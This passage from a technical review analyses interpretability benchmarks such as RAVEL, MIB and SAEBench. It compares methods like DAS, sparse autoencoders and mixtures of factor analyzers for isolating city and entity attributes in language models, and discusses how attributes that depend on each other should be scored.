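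Full replacement also benefits from the same coincidences. If it turned the base city completely into the source city, it would pass every question about the country, as well as the questions about continent and language when the two cities share those values. With the shares just estimated, it would score about 59 on country, so a method can score 57 without any isolation.

An appendix to MIB supports this by separating source prompts that ask about an attribute from neutral Wikipedia sentences. With neutral sources, replacing the full vector scored around or below 50 on the country attribute in Gemma-2 at every layer. The 57 must therefore come mainly from sources that ask a question, and Mueller and colleagues warn that these can produce false positives when the source and base have the same answer. DAS also scored somewhat lower with neutral sources but still had a clear effect in the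 middle layers.

The estimates also change how the three attributes compare. DAS's best score on Llama-3.1 is 83 for continent and 64 for country. Measured from the score an ineffective swap would get, DAS covers 55% of the distance to a perfect score for continent, 27% for country and 32% for language. Continent is still the easiest of the three, but an ineffective swap would already get 62 of its 83 points. The best scores of PCA and the sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1's language (57 each) are only about one point above an ineffective swap. Several of the averages over layers are below 50, so at many layers the swap did more harm than good.

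That appendix breaks the results down by layer, by token and by type of source prompt, but not by whether the question was about the target. We therefore can't tell from MIB whether the reversals seen on RAVEL also occur in the newer models. The nearest comparison is with multi-task DAS on new cities in Llama2-7B:

| Attribute | Multi-task DAS on RAVEL: Cause | Multi-task DAS on RAVEL: Isolation | Midpoint | DAS in MIB, Llama-3.1, best layer |
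|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 | 92.1 | 80.7 | 83 |
| Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 64 |
| Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69.1 | 70 |

The merged scores for continent and language are nearly the same in RAVEL and MIB, even though the models and the number of attributes to preserve differ. On RAVEL, we know that most of the errors were failures to change the target. In MIB, the errors behind DAS's score of 70 on language could be mostly of that kind, or mostly failures to preserve the other attributes.

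### Later entries on the same test

Other researchers have since improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two methods that extend DAS, both from a team that submitted RAVEL results only for Llama-3.1. The "orthogonal" method passes the features through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The "non-linear" method also adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training.

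The orthogonal method averaged 84 on continent, 70 on country and 72 on language across layers, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The non-linear method averaged 83, 70 and 72, so its extra network did not improve these scores. The largest gain at the best layer was on country, from 64 for DAS to 79 for the orthogonal method. The sum of the cause and isolation scores must have risen by 30 points, but the whole rise could be in either score. The organizers also raise the separate question of whether these gains reflect variables that the model really uses.

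The method that Shafran and colleagues propose is called a mixture of factor analyzers, or MFA. Whereas PCA and sparse autoencoders describe every hidden vector with one set of directions, an MFA divides the space into regions. Each region k has a center μ and a few directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W. A vector x in that region is

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z_k+\varepsilon$$

where z says where the vector lies within the region and ε is noise. The training uses no labels and no swaps. It adjusts the centers, the directions and the noise to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. For RAVEL, Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs with 25 or 50 regions, and 10 or 20 directions in each, to vectors from the benchmark's own training prompts. As with the other unsupervised featurizers in MIB, a mask trained on swaps then chose what to copy.

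These are the best-layer scores for continent, country and language, in that order:

| Method | Scores from | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Mueller and colleagues | 85 / 67 / 70 | 83 / 64 / 70 |
| DAS | Shafran and colleagues | 84.2 / 67.7 / 69.7 | 81.1 / 64.1 / 69.1 |
| MFA | Shafran and colleagues | 85.7 / 60.0 / 64.0 | 81.6 / 62.8 / 67.3 |
| Orthogonal | Shared task | not entered | 89 / 79 / 79 |
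| Non-linear | Shared task | not entered | 89 / 78 / 79 |

MFA beats PCA and the sparse autoencoder on every attribute in both models, and it beats the neuron mask in five cases out of six. That is a strong result for a featurizer that learns without labels. Shafran and colleagues also report that MFA beats DAS on continent, but this claim is fragile. On Llama-3.1, MFA's lead is half a point and depends on a DAS score of 81.1. Shafran and colleagues took the other methods' scores from MIB, yet MIB's published table gives 83 for DAS, which would put DAS ahead. They also tried several sizes of MFA and reported the one that scored best on the validation data, which tends to raise a method's score slightly.

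It is less clear what the MFA found. When Shafran and colleagues let the mask use only the centers of the regions on Gemma-2, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86, 59 and 64), which suggests that knowing which region a city falls in is enough. But a single factor analysis, which has no separate regions, also matched the MFA on RAVEL, so RAVEL gives no evidence that dividing the space into regions helps. MIB's multiple-choice task does give such evidence. On that task, using only the centers lowered the score on Gemma-2 from 80 to 39, and a single factor analysis scored 35.

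On Llama-3.1, the MFA's continent score is 80 at the first layer and 82 at the last, with a dip in between. By the last few layers, the sparse autoencoder's score has fallen back to about 62, and a swap at the city's name should no longer matter. The MFA's late scores presumably come from swaps at the prompt's last token, where the model is already forming its answer. A score from that token is weak evidence of where the model keeps a city's continent, even though it counts the same in the table.

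Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, change how the experimenter specifies the right answer. Their method learns a subspace to swap, as DAS does, but it needs no table of correct facts. The experimenter lists the possible answers, and the method reads off how the unaltered model divides its probability among them. Call this division q(b) for the base prompt and q(s) for the source, which here stands for the model's answer about the target attribute of the source city. The division that the model should show after the swap is

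$$\tau=\gamma\,q(s)+(1-\gamma)\,q(b)$$

The switch γ is 1 if the base prompt is about the target attribute and 0 otherwise. Training optimizes for the source's answer when γ is 1 (cause) and for keeping the probabilities of the base's own answers unchanged when γ is 0 (isolation). This isolation requirement is stricter than RAVEL's in one respect, because a swap that makes "French" less likely adds to the loss even if the top answer stays the same. It is more lenient in another, because the model may keep its original mistakes.

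Muratore and Mathis report that the method performs on par with supervised alignment on MIB, given the same amount of data and training. The benchmark again merges cause and isolation into one accuracy. Both the switch and MIB's causal model already label every test question as a test of one or the other, so reporting two accuracies would only require sorting the existing answers into two groups.

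## How well do sparse autoencoder features do, and how much depends on the way they are tested?

RAVEL's sparse autoencoder ranked last of the seven methods on Cause and second on Isolation. One explanation is that the few selected features carry too little of an attribute to change the model's answer, so swapping them changes little else either. This explanation fits 10 of the 23 attributes. Later studies used other autoencoders and chose the features by testing swaps. Two of these studies also tested plain neurons and found that autoencoder features did no better.

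### Three kinds of result behind one average

The table sorts the attribute scores that Huang and colleagues published for new entities into three groups.

| Effect of the swap | Attributes | Average Cause | Average Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed little | City: continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone. Verb: definition, pronunciation. Object: category, size, texture | 11.9 | 91.4 |
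| Rarely changed the target but spoiled other answers | Laureate: award year, birth year. Occupation: duty, industry, work location | 5.8 | 71.0 |
| Changed a lot | City: country. Laureate: country of birth, field, gender. Verb: past tense, singular. Object: color. Occupation: gender bias | 64.8 | 39.5 |

No attribute has a Cause score between 29 and 49, so the autoencoder's overall Cause score of 29.2 doesn't describe a typical feature.

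The first group fits the explanation, but a method could score high on Isolation without scoring so low on Cause. For a city's time zone, the autoencoder scored 13.6 on Cause and 91.1 on Isolation, while multi-task DAS scored 62.4 and 92.9. For longitude, the autoencoder scored 21.2 and 93.3, and multi-task DAS scored 46.0 and 93.1.

In the second group, poor reconstruction may be part of the problem. When the target was a laureate's award year or birth year, the autoencoder and the neuron mask each changed it in less than 1% of tests, but the neuron mask preserved 92% and 99% of the other answers, while the autoencoder preserved only 80%. For the three occupation attributes, reconstruction is unlikely to be the main cause of low isolation, because the neuron mask has an exact inverse and its isolation was about as low as the autoencoder's.

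The third group contradicts the explanation. The feature for a city's country scored 70.0 on Cause and 40.4 on Isolation, almost the same as the neuron mask (70.6 and 44.8). For a verb's past tense, the autoencoder scored 87.3 and 15.4, and the neuron mask scored 88.7 and 16.3. For an object's color, the autoencoder nearly matched PCA. These swaps replaced much of the entity.

Tuning explains which group an attribute falls into better than the number of possible answers does, as was also the case for DAS on verbs. Countries have 158 values and languages 159, yet the country feature had a large effect and the language feature almost none. The two scores add up to an average of 103 in the first group and 104 in the third, so a slight difference in the data could move an attribute from one to the other. An object's category did move, scoring 7.9 on Cause and 94.2 on Isolation with new entities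 but 70.0 and 39.9 with familiar ones.

The autoencoder therefore ranks low on Cause partly because tuning often favored a small feature. It is still weaker than the neuron mask when the two scores are combined, since the mask has the higher Disentangle score on 19 of the 23 attributes.

### Why a classifier may pick the wrong features

The classifier that chose the autoencoder's features may have kept some that predict an attribute but that later layers don't use. Swapping those features would have no effect.

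Researchers often rank features by how closely their activity tracks a behavior on ordinary prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a general argument that no ranking based only on such prompts can establish how a model will respond to an edit. Two models can behave identically on all ordinary prompts, and so get the same ranking, yet respond differently to an edit that moves the hidden vector in a direction it never moves on those prompts. This is a logical limit and doesn't show how often such rankings fail in practice.

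A second problem comes from sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another, as being in India implies being in Asia. An autoencoder with separate features for both would have to activate two features for every Indian city. It can activate just one if it learns a feature for India and another for "Asia except India". The second feature would be inactive for Mumbai, so a swap that copied only that feature would carry over nothing about Asia. Absorption could explain why the continent feature in RAVEL changed so few answers, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it.

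### What differs between the studies

| | Huang and colleagues | Chaudhary and Geiger | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama2-7B | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
| Autoencoders | Their own, with 16,384 features | Four public ones | Seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features |
| Training text | Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity | General text | General text |
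| What picks the features | A classifier | A mask trained on swaps | A mask trained on swaps |
| Reconstruction error | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Attributes tested | 23 | 2 | 6 |

The amount of training data also differs greatly. Huang and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100,000 hidden vectors, one per sentence, while Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens. RAVEL's original result is therefore weak evidence about the larger autoencoders that researchers use now.

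Selecting features with a mask avoids the problem with selecting them by classifier, but the mask is trained using swaps, as in MIB. A good score then depends on both the features and the mask.

### Four public autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger wanted to give autoencoders an easy test. They kept only the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small gets right. Each prompt began with five worked examples. For each of the two targets they made 1,600 swaps and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Plain neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference, and every method used a trained mask.

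The OpenAI autoencoder keeps only the most active features for each vector. The Bloom autoencoder has the standard design. The two from Apollo were also trained to preserve the language model's output after reconstruction, and one of them was trained to preserve later hidden vectors too. The table shows the results at layer 1. Its last column shows how often the model still answered correctly in the country and continent datasets when its vector was reconstructed without swapping anything.

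| Features | Country target: Cause / Isolation | Continent target: Cause / Isolation | Correct after rebuilding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 95 / 95 |
| Bloom | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 56 / 47 |
| Apollo, output only | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 67 / 35 |
| Apollo, output and later layers | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 1 / 0 |

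Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that autoencoders struggle to match neurons and that none comes close to DAS. Only the OpenAI autoencoder matched the neurons. Its Disentangle scores at layer 1 were 73 for both targets, against 71 and 72 for the neurons. At layer 5 they were 70 for both, against 73 and 72. With about 320 test swaps per target, differences this small are weak evidence that either is better.

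Matching the neurons is also an undemanding test here. About half of the pairs seem to share a continent, so replacing everything for the country target or nothing for the continent target would score about 75. The neuron mask, as described earlier, came close to doing this. The OpenAI mask leaned the same way, swapping about 71% of the active features for country and 32% for continent, so neither result shows that the features separate the two attributes.

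The other three autoencoders scored lower, and Chaudhary and Geiger infer that these autoencoders' features mix country and continent even more than neurons do. Damage from reconstruction explains the scores at least as well. With the first Apollo autoencoder, the model got only 24% of the continent questions right after a country swap. But about half of the pairs share a continent, and a swap between two European cities should leave the answer as "Europe" however much the features mix country and continent. The model must therefore have gotten many questions wrong whose answers the swap should not have changed.

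The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this explanation or any other. When the vector was only rebuilt, with no swap, the model got almost no questions right, yet it got 86% of the country questions right after a swap through the same decoder. One of the two measurements is probably wrong or was made with a different setup.

At layer 5, the Bloom autoencoder's reconstruction did much less damage, preserving 77% and 86% of answers, and its Disentangle scores rose from 43 to 64 and from 45 to 62. Reconstruction quality can therefore shift an autoencoder's score by about 20 points.

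### Adding the reconstruction error back

An experimenter can prevent this damage. Let z be the autoencoder's features for the base vector, z′ the same features after the swap, and D and b the decoder's weights and bias. The reconstruction error is e = h − (Dz + b), the part of the base vector h that the autoencoder fails to capture. Adding it back after the swap gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = Dz' + b + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

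If the experimenter swaps nothing, z′ equals z and the result is exactly the original vector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that researchers must separate an edit's effect from the damage done by reconstruction, and that keeping e does this. It adds that the edited vector may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in some of their other tests but not in their RAVEL test. Although adding it back prevents damage, they found that it lowered the Cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 2 points. The likely reason is that the error still contains information about the base city.

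For example, suppose later layers compute the country from one number, which is −10 for Paris and +10 for Tokyo. The features account for −7 and +7 of it, and the errors for the remaining −3 and +3. If the experimenter replaces all of Paris's features with Tokyo's and leaves the error out, the number becomes +7. If the experimenter then adds Paris's error back, the number drops to +4, which is closer to Paris's −10 than +7 was.

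A 2-point drop in the Disentangle score means that the sum of Cause and Isolation fell by 4. Isolation may therefore have risen while Cause fell by more, since a leftover trace of Paris helps preserve French as the language. The choice between leaving out the reconstruction error and adding it back can also favor different autoencoders. Leaving it out penalizes poor reconstruction, while adding it back penalizes autoencoders that leave much of the target attribute in the error.

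### SAEBench's results

Karvonen and colleagues run their tests on cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model does best. For each autoencoder they train a multi-task mask on 7,000 swaps, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and test it on another 3,000.

The seven designs differ mainly in how they keep features inactive. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity, where roughly 40 to 200 features are active at once. They arrange their features in nested sets, the smallest containing the first few thousand, and each set must rebuild the vector by itself. This discourages the autoencoder from splitting a general concept into many narrow ones. The standard ReLU design, which Huang and colleagues used, scored worst.

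Scores on RAVEL also rose with the number of active features and were best above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when very few features can be active, each has to combine several concepts. Matryoshka often lost its advantage above 200 active features, so a design that wins at 100 may not win at 500. A ranking of designs therefore needs to cover several levels of sparsity, just as a ranking of methods needs to cover several feature sizes.

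Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS together with a mask as an upper reference, and it reached a Disentangle score of 87. On the same test, Chanin measured about 70 for two public autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection. The reference was trained for ten passes through the data and the autoencoder masks for only two, so some of the gap could come from the difference in training.

A score of 70 is much higher than the autoencoder's result in the original RAVEL, but much of the improvement probably comes from an easier test. On the same six attributes, Huang and colleagues' scores for new entities average 52 for the autoencoder and 73 for multi-task DAS. Both methods score far higher in SAEBench, and the gap between them shrinks only from 21 points to 17. The language models, the layers and the number of attributes to preserve all differ, so this comparison can't show how much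 the trained mask helped. Testing the same autoencoder with both a classifier and a mask would measure that directly.

### Do Cause and Isolation rank autoencoders differently?

Karvonen and colleagues discuss their RAVEL results in terms of the merged score. Chanin reports the two parts for the Gemma Scope autoencoders, averaged over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations after the ± signs:

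| Width | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 features | 65.5 ± 0.8 | 73.6 ± 1.1 | 69.6 ± 0.3 |
| About 65,000 features | 67.6 ± 1.9 | 73.6 ± 1.8 | 70.6 ± 0.1 |

The wider autoencoder scores higher on Cause and the same on Isolation, so the order doesn't reverse. Its lead on Cause is borderline even with five runs, but its one-point lead on the merged score is reliable.

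The merged score varies less between runs because Isolation falls when Cause rises. The mask probably swaps more in some runs than in others, which moves the same autoencoder along its trade-off curve between Cause and Isolation.

This noise makes it hard to find reversals between similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. A different variant scored highest on Cause each time. The same variant scored highest on Isolation all three times, although the choice of variant explained only 10% of the variation in scores. Even four autoencoders chosen to be very different differed in Cause and Isolation by no more than the fluctuations between training checkpoints.

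*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also reports both Cause and Isolation scores. Among four of its autoencoders, the one with the highest Cause score (71.3) has the lowest Isolation score (76.4). But this pattern may be due to chance, because the four differ by at most 1.8 points on Cause and 1.4 on Isolation, and individual scores have error margins of up to 1.5 points.

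Chanin recommends reporting the Disentangle score and avoiding the separate Cause and Isolation scores. This is sensible for ranking autoencoders when only one run is possible, but the Disentangle score alone doesn't show whether a feature fails to change the target or changes too much else. To find that out, averaging several runs or plotting Cause against Isolation at several mask sizes would be better than dropping the separate scores.

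### Random directions can score well too

Two 2026 experiments tested whether an autoencoder must have learned anything about the model to score well. Chanin took a Gemma Scope autoencoder and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature wrote in another feature's direction. The Disentangle score fell from 69.7 to 29.0, almost the same as the 29.1 scored by an autoencoder with random weights.

The test clearly detects a broken autoencoder, but the drop in score is weak evidence that the test measures disentanglement. If doing nothing scores about 50 here, as the definitions suggest, a score of 29 means the vector rebuilt by the decoder made many of the model's answers wrong. With the reconstruction error added back, even a shuffled decoder could score about 50, because the mask could leave everything unswapped.

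*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoder's directions at random values, so the autoencoders could not learn which directions the model uses. The autoencoders still scored between 57 and 62 on RAVEL. The paper concludes that causal editing scores alone cannot distinguish learned features from random ones.

The trained mask probably explains much of this result. An autoencoder has many more directions than the hidden vector has dimensions. With thousands of random directions and thousands of labeled swaps, mask training may produce a combination that changes the country more than the language. A score around 60 is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Chanin's score of 70 could reflect some benefit from learning, but it comes from a separate study, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. The most useful control would be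 a frozen autoencoder with the same width and sparsity, tested with the same mask training.

An average score can also hide variation in a feature's effects. A feature with a Cause score of 50 could work halfway on every city, or perfectly on half of them and not at all on the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies whether the same edit has a consistent effect in different contexts, including edits to RAVEL's city and country features. Earlier work that it reviews found that steering a model along a direction can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

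### Are they better than neurons?

Mueller and colleagues conclude from MIB that sparse autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons for locating causal variables, and their city results, reported above, support this. They tested larger models than Chaudhary and Geiger did and chose the features with a trained mask, so neither GPT-2's limited knowledge nor selection by classifier can explain the autoencoders' weak results on MIB.

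Defenders of autoencoders can reply that these benchmarks test the wrong thing. To use DAS, someone must first name a variable and supply labeled examples. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it may reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Karvonen and colleagues note that tests based on human labels cover only a small part of what a model represents, and so examine only a fraction of an autoencoder's features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also argues that a reusable set of features can help researchers explore beyond a task chosen in advance.

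The reply is fair about exploration, since RAVEL's scores don't reflect unexpected discoveries. Someone who has labeled pairs and wants to change a city's country should use DAS, but DAS is not a substitute for a tool that suggests variables.

It is less convincing as a defense of the stronger claim that autoencoders split a hidden vector into the model's own concepts. Language models use a city's country to answer questions, so a good set of concepts should let an experimenter change the country without changing other attributes. The mask can swap as many features as it needs, so it could combine separate features for France and Japan even if the autoencoder had no single feature for country. It still did no better than a mask over neurons, which suggests that the features either miss part of the country attribute or also carry other attributes.

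## What should isolation require when attributes depend on one another?

When a swap makes the model place Paris in Japan, RAVEL's Isolation score still counts "Europe" as the right continent and "Asia" as wrong, because the swap targeted only the country. But Japan is in Asia, so the answers "Japan" and "Europe" can't both be true.

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate isolation with a milder case, in which Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French. That would be odd but possible, whereas a city cannot be in both Japan and Europe.

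### Three ways the model could work

The right answer depends less on geography than on how the model arrives at the continent. In a causal model, setting a variable changes whatever the model computes from that variable and nothing else. Suppose the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo:

| How the model might work | After a country swap | After a continent swap |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up each attribute separately | Japan, Europe | France, Asia |
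| It looks up the country and derives the continent from it | Japan, Asia | France, Asia |
| It uses one representation of location for both | Japan, Asia | Japan, Asia |

The causal model that Mueller and colleagues use in MIB assumes that a language model looks up each attribute separately, and RAVEL's labels reflect the same assumption. If a language model instead derives the continent from the country, a perfect feature for country will lose points on isolation.

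The loss can be large. If, as estimated earlier, about 25% of MIB's pairs share a continent, a country feature that is perfect except that the continent always follows the country would score about 81%: 50 points from the country questions, 25 from the language questions and 6 from the continent questions where the two cities agree. The best country score reported above is 79, so MIB's totals are consistent with the continent following the country every time. The loss would be smaller in RAVEL, where the continent is only one of five attributes to preserve. If the same share of pairs agreed there, Isolation would fall to about 85 and the Disentangle score to about 92.

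### Kinds of dependence in the data

In some pairs of city attributes, such as country and continent, one determines the other. Huang and colleagues also included pairs with a weaker dependence, such as time zone and country, where the time zone predicts the country but not with certainty.

Time zone also overlaps with continent in its wording, because many answers include the continent's name, as in "Asia/Shanghai". If a swap changes Shanghai's continent to Europe, the model must still begin the time zone with "Asia" to pass the Isolation test.

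Swaps can also produce contradictions about Nobel laureates. A swap could give someone born in 1943 a prize from 1921, and the Isolation score would require the birth year to stay at 1943.

Isolation is a fair requirement for latitude and longitude, since moving a city north doesn't change its longitude. Country and language are partly dependent. Most cities have the same main language as their country, but Montreal doesn't.

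### Which pairs separate?

The Isolation score averages over all the other attributes, so it doesn't show which of them changed. To show this, Huang and colleagues drew heat maps for cities, with a column for each feature and a row for each attribute. Each cell gives the share of swaps after which that attribute took the source city's value. A perfect method would have high values on the diagonal, where feature and attribute match, and low values everywhere else. In the map for DAS, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time.

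Every DAS feature for cities also changed the continent and the time zone, perhaps partly because there are few continents. A swap that moves Paris only roughly toward Tokyo could produce "Asia", but producing Tokyo's longitude takes much more precision.

Country and language are hard to separate, as are latitude and longitude, although language and continent can be separated. In both of the hard pairs, intervening on a feature that DAS learned for one attribute also changed the other. Multi-task DAS greatly reduced these unwanted changes but, according to Huang and colleagues, still could not isolate the attributes.

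"Could not isolate" is a strong description for latitude and longitude. On new cities, the longitude feature of multi-task DAS had an Isolation score of 93.1, averaged over five attributes. Even if every error concerned latitude, the feature preserved latitude in at least 65% of tests. Likewise, the latitude feature preserved longitude in at least 57%. However, these features changed their own targets in fewer than half of the tests, which makes preserving the other coordinate easier. The minimums are much lower for country and language. The country feature preserved the language in at least 13% of tests, and the language feature preserved the country in at least 32%.

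All five supervised methods (the adversarial probe, the two neuron masks, DAS and multi-task DAS) had trouble with the same pairs, although they train on different objectives and find different features.

### A limit of the methods or a fact about the model?

Huang and colleagues warn that a feature with perfect Cause and Isolation scores may not exist, because the model itself may not keep two attributes apart. A low score may therefore reflect how the model organizes its knowledge, or it may mean that the methods failed to find a separation that exists.

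Because five methods agree, one particular training objective is unlikely to be the cause. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because they all use the same token and layer, are trained on the same cities, and swap a linear subspace while leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. (A set of neurons is a special case of such a subspace.) As the two-dimensional example showed, a rotation can fail to separate two read-outs that a more general invertible map would separate.

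A feature that works on new cities would show that a given pair of attributes can be separated, at least at that place in the model. Chaudhary and Geiger came close to finding one for country and continent in GPT-2 small, where DAS scored above 90 on both Cause and Isolation. They conclude that the two attributes have separate linear subspaces. So even a pair in which one attribute determines the other can be separable. The result is also evidence against GPT-2 deriving the continent from the country after the layer of the swap, though the model may have done so earlier. But they tested only familiar cities and neither of the hard pairs.

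Failures are harder to interpret, because a better method might still succeed. One could start by training the methods on more pairs of cities like Madrid and Lima, which share a language but not a country, or Montreal and Toronto, which share a country but not a language. These pairs separate two attributes that usually go together. If a flexible method still failed after training on many of them, the model would be a more likely explanation than the method.

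It would also help to know which inputs a feature fails on. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs by whether swaps between them work. They keep the prompts that the model answers correctly, and link two prompts if swaps in both directions give the right answer. Then they search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

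They show this on a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs where it worked were mostly ones where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. The subspace was tracking C, and the 22% of failures were not random.

Li and colleagues also apply the method to factual recall using RAVEL. If a language feature worked only for cities like Montreal, where the main language differs from that of most of the country, it would suggest that the model usually derives a city's language from its country and stores it separately for the exceptions. If the failures were scattered at random, the method would be the more likely cause.

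Research on knowledge editing, which changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, offers some support for attributing poor isolation to the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes to other facts come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space. If so, changing one attribute would tend to change attributes correlated with it, however well the editor chose the target.

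### A benchmark that rewards related changes

Some tests of knowledge editing require changes that RAVEL penalizes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that an edit should also change the facts that follow from it, and they call these changes ripple effects. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, then by their standard the language spoken in Rome should change to French, which RAVEL would count as a failure of isolation.

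Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

- **Logical generalization:** facts that follow logically from the edit change. A new mother, for example, brings new siblings.
- **Compositionality I:** the model can combine the edit with facts about the new answer. If Prince gains a sibling, the professions of Prince's siblings may change.
- **Compositionality II:** the model can reach the edited fact through another entity, such as "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records".
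- **Subject aliasing:** the edit also holds under another name for the same entity.
- **Preservation:** adding one sibling doesn't erase the others.
- **Relation specificity:** unrelated facts stay the same. Prince's mother doesn't change because Prince gains a sibling.

Relation specificity is close to RAVEL's Isolation score, but it leaves out the relations that ought to change. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and added rules for working out the new answers. RAVEL in effect uses an empty list of dependent attributes. An explicit list is more reasonable when facts are connected, but someone has to decide what goes on it, and those decisions can be debatable, as with the language of a city.

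Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that edit a model's weights, counting only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. These are the average accuracies on GPT-2 XL:

| Editing method | Related facts change (logical generalization) | Unrelated facts stay (relation specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 39.1 |

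The editors did badly at both changing related facts and preserving unrelated ones. MEND was best at the first and worst at the second, much like the reversals on RAVEL, though the gaps are small for unrelated facts. Cohen and colleagues examined the failures and found that most answers were wrong or evasive rather than left at their old values, so a related fact can change without becoming consistent with the edit.

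Cohen and colleagues got better results with a simple prompt, which left the weights alone and put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that". On edits of randomly chosen facts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prompt scored 71.1 on logical generalization, compared with 54.3 for ROME, and 69.6 on relation specificity, compared with 38.9. The same kind of prompt could serve as a comparison for RAVEL. If a model told to imagine Paris in Japan answers "Asia" for the continent but "French" for the language, it infers that the continent changes with the country and the language does not. That would not show that it makes those inferences at the city's token, where the swap takes place.

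*ChainEdit* (2025), which describes a later editing method, says that RippleEdits measures both wanted and unwanted changes. *ChainEdit* calls logical generalization the hardest category, because the model has to combine the new fact with its existing chains of reasoning.

The two benchmarks have different goals, since model editing aims to keep a model's facts consistent, while RAVEL tests whether a proposed feature carries one attribute and no others. But even in RAVEL, if changing the country also changes the continent, that doesn't prove the country feature is wrong. Reporting each pair of attributes separately would be more informative. An unwanted change could then still count as a failure for latitude and longitude, but not necessarily for country and continent.

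### Testing concepts that are independent by design

Another way around the problem is to choose concepts that don't constrain each other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a paper presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, generate sentences from a grammar that controls four of them:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
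- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. A sentence about science could also be negative or in the past tense, so if changing the domain also changes the sentiment, logical dependence between the two can't justify it.

The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set has 1,007. To study correlated concepts, Mueller, Lee and colleagues included more positive sentences about science, which raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science topic in steps from 0 to 1. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the hidden vectors of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One type, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between two sentences' vectors. They used linear probes trained on labels as the upper reference.

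The first test measured how well single features track the concepts. Each concept's score was its correlation with the feature that correlates most strongly with it, and these scores were averaged. Probes scored clearly higher than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, while those of the shift autoencoders held steady up to 1.

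More detailed measures showed why the autoencoders fell short. Disentanglement is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Completeness is 1 if a single feature is enough to predict a concept, and falls as the concept spreads over more features. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Predicting a concept nearly as well as possible generally took about ten features.

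These results suggest that changing a feature should affect only its own concept, though perhaps too weakly. In RAVEL's terms, one would expect low Cause scores and high Isolation scores. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered the model by setting the autoencoder feature best correlated with a concept to five times its highest value in the training data and adding the reconstruction error back. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

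Let Δ with subscripts i and j be the change in concept value j (for example, "positive") after steering the feature for value i. The selectivity of the feature is

$$\text{Selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where j runs over the values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. Independence compares the same intended effect with the total effect that the other concepts' features have on value i. The table gives averages, with the best single result in brackets:

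| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
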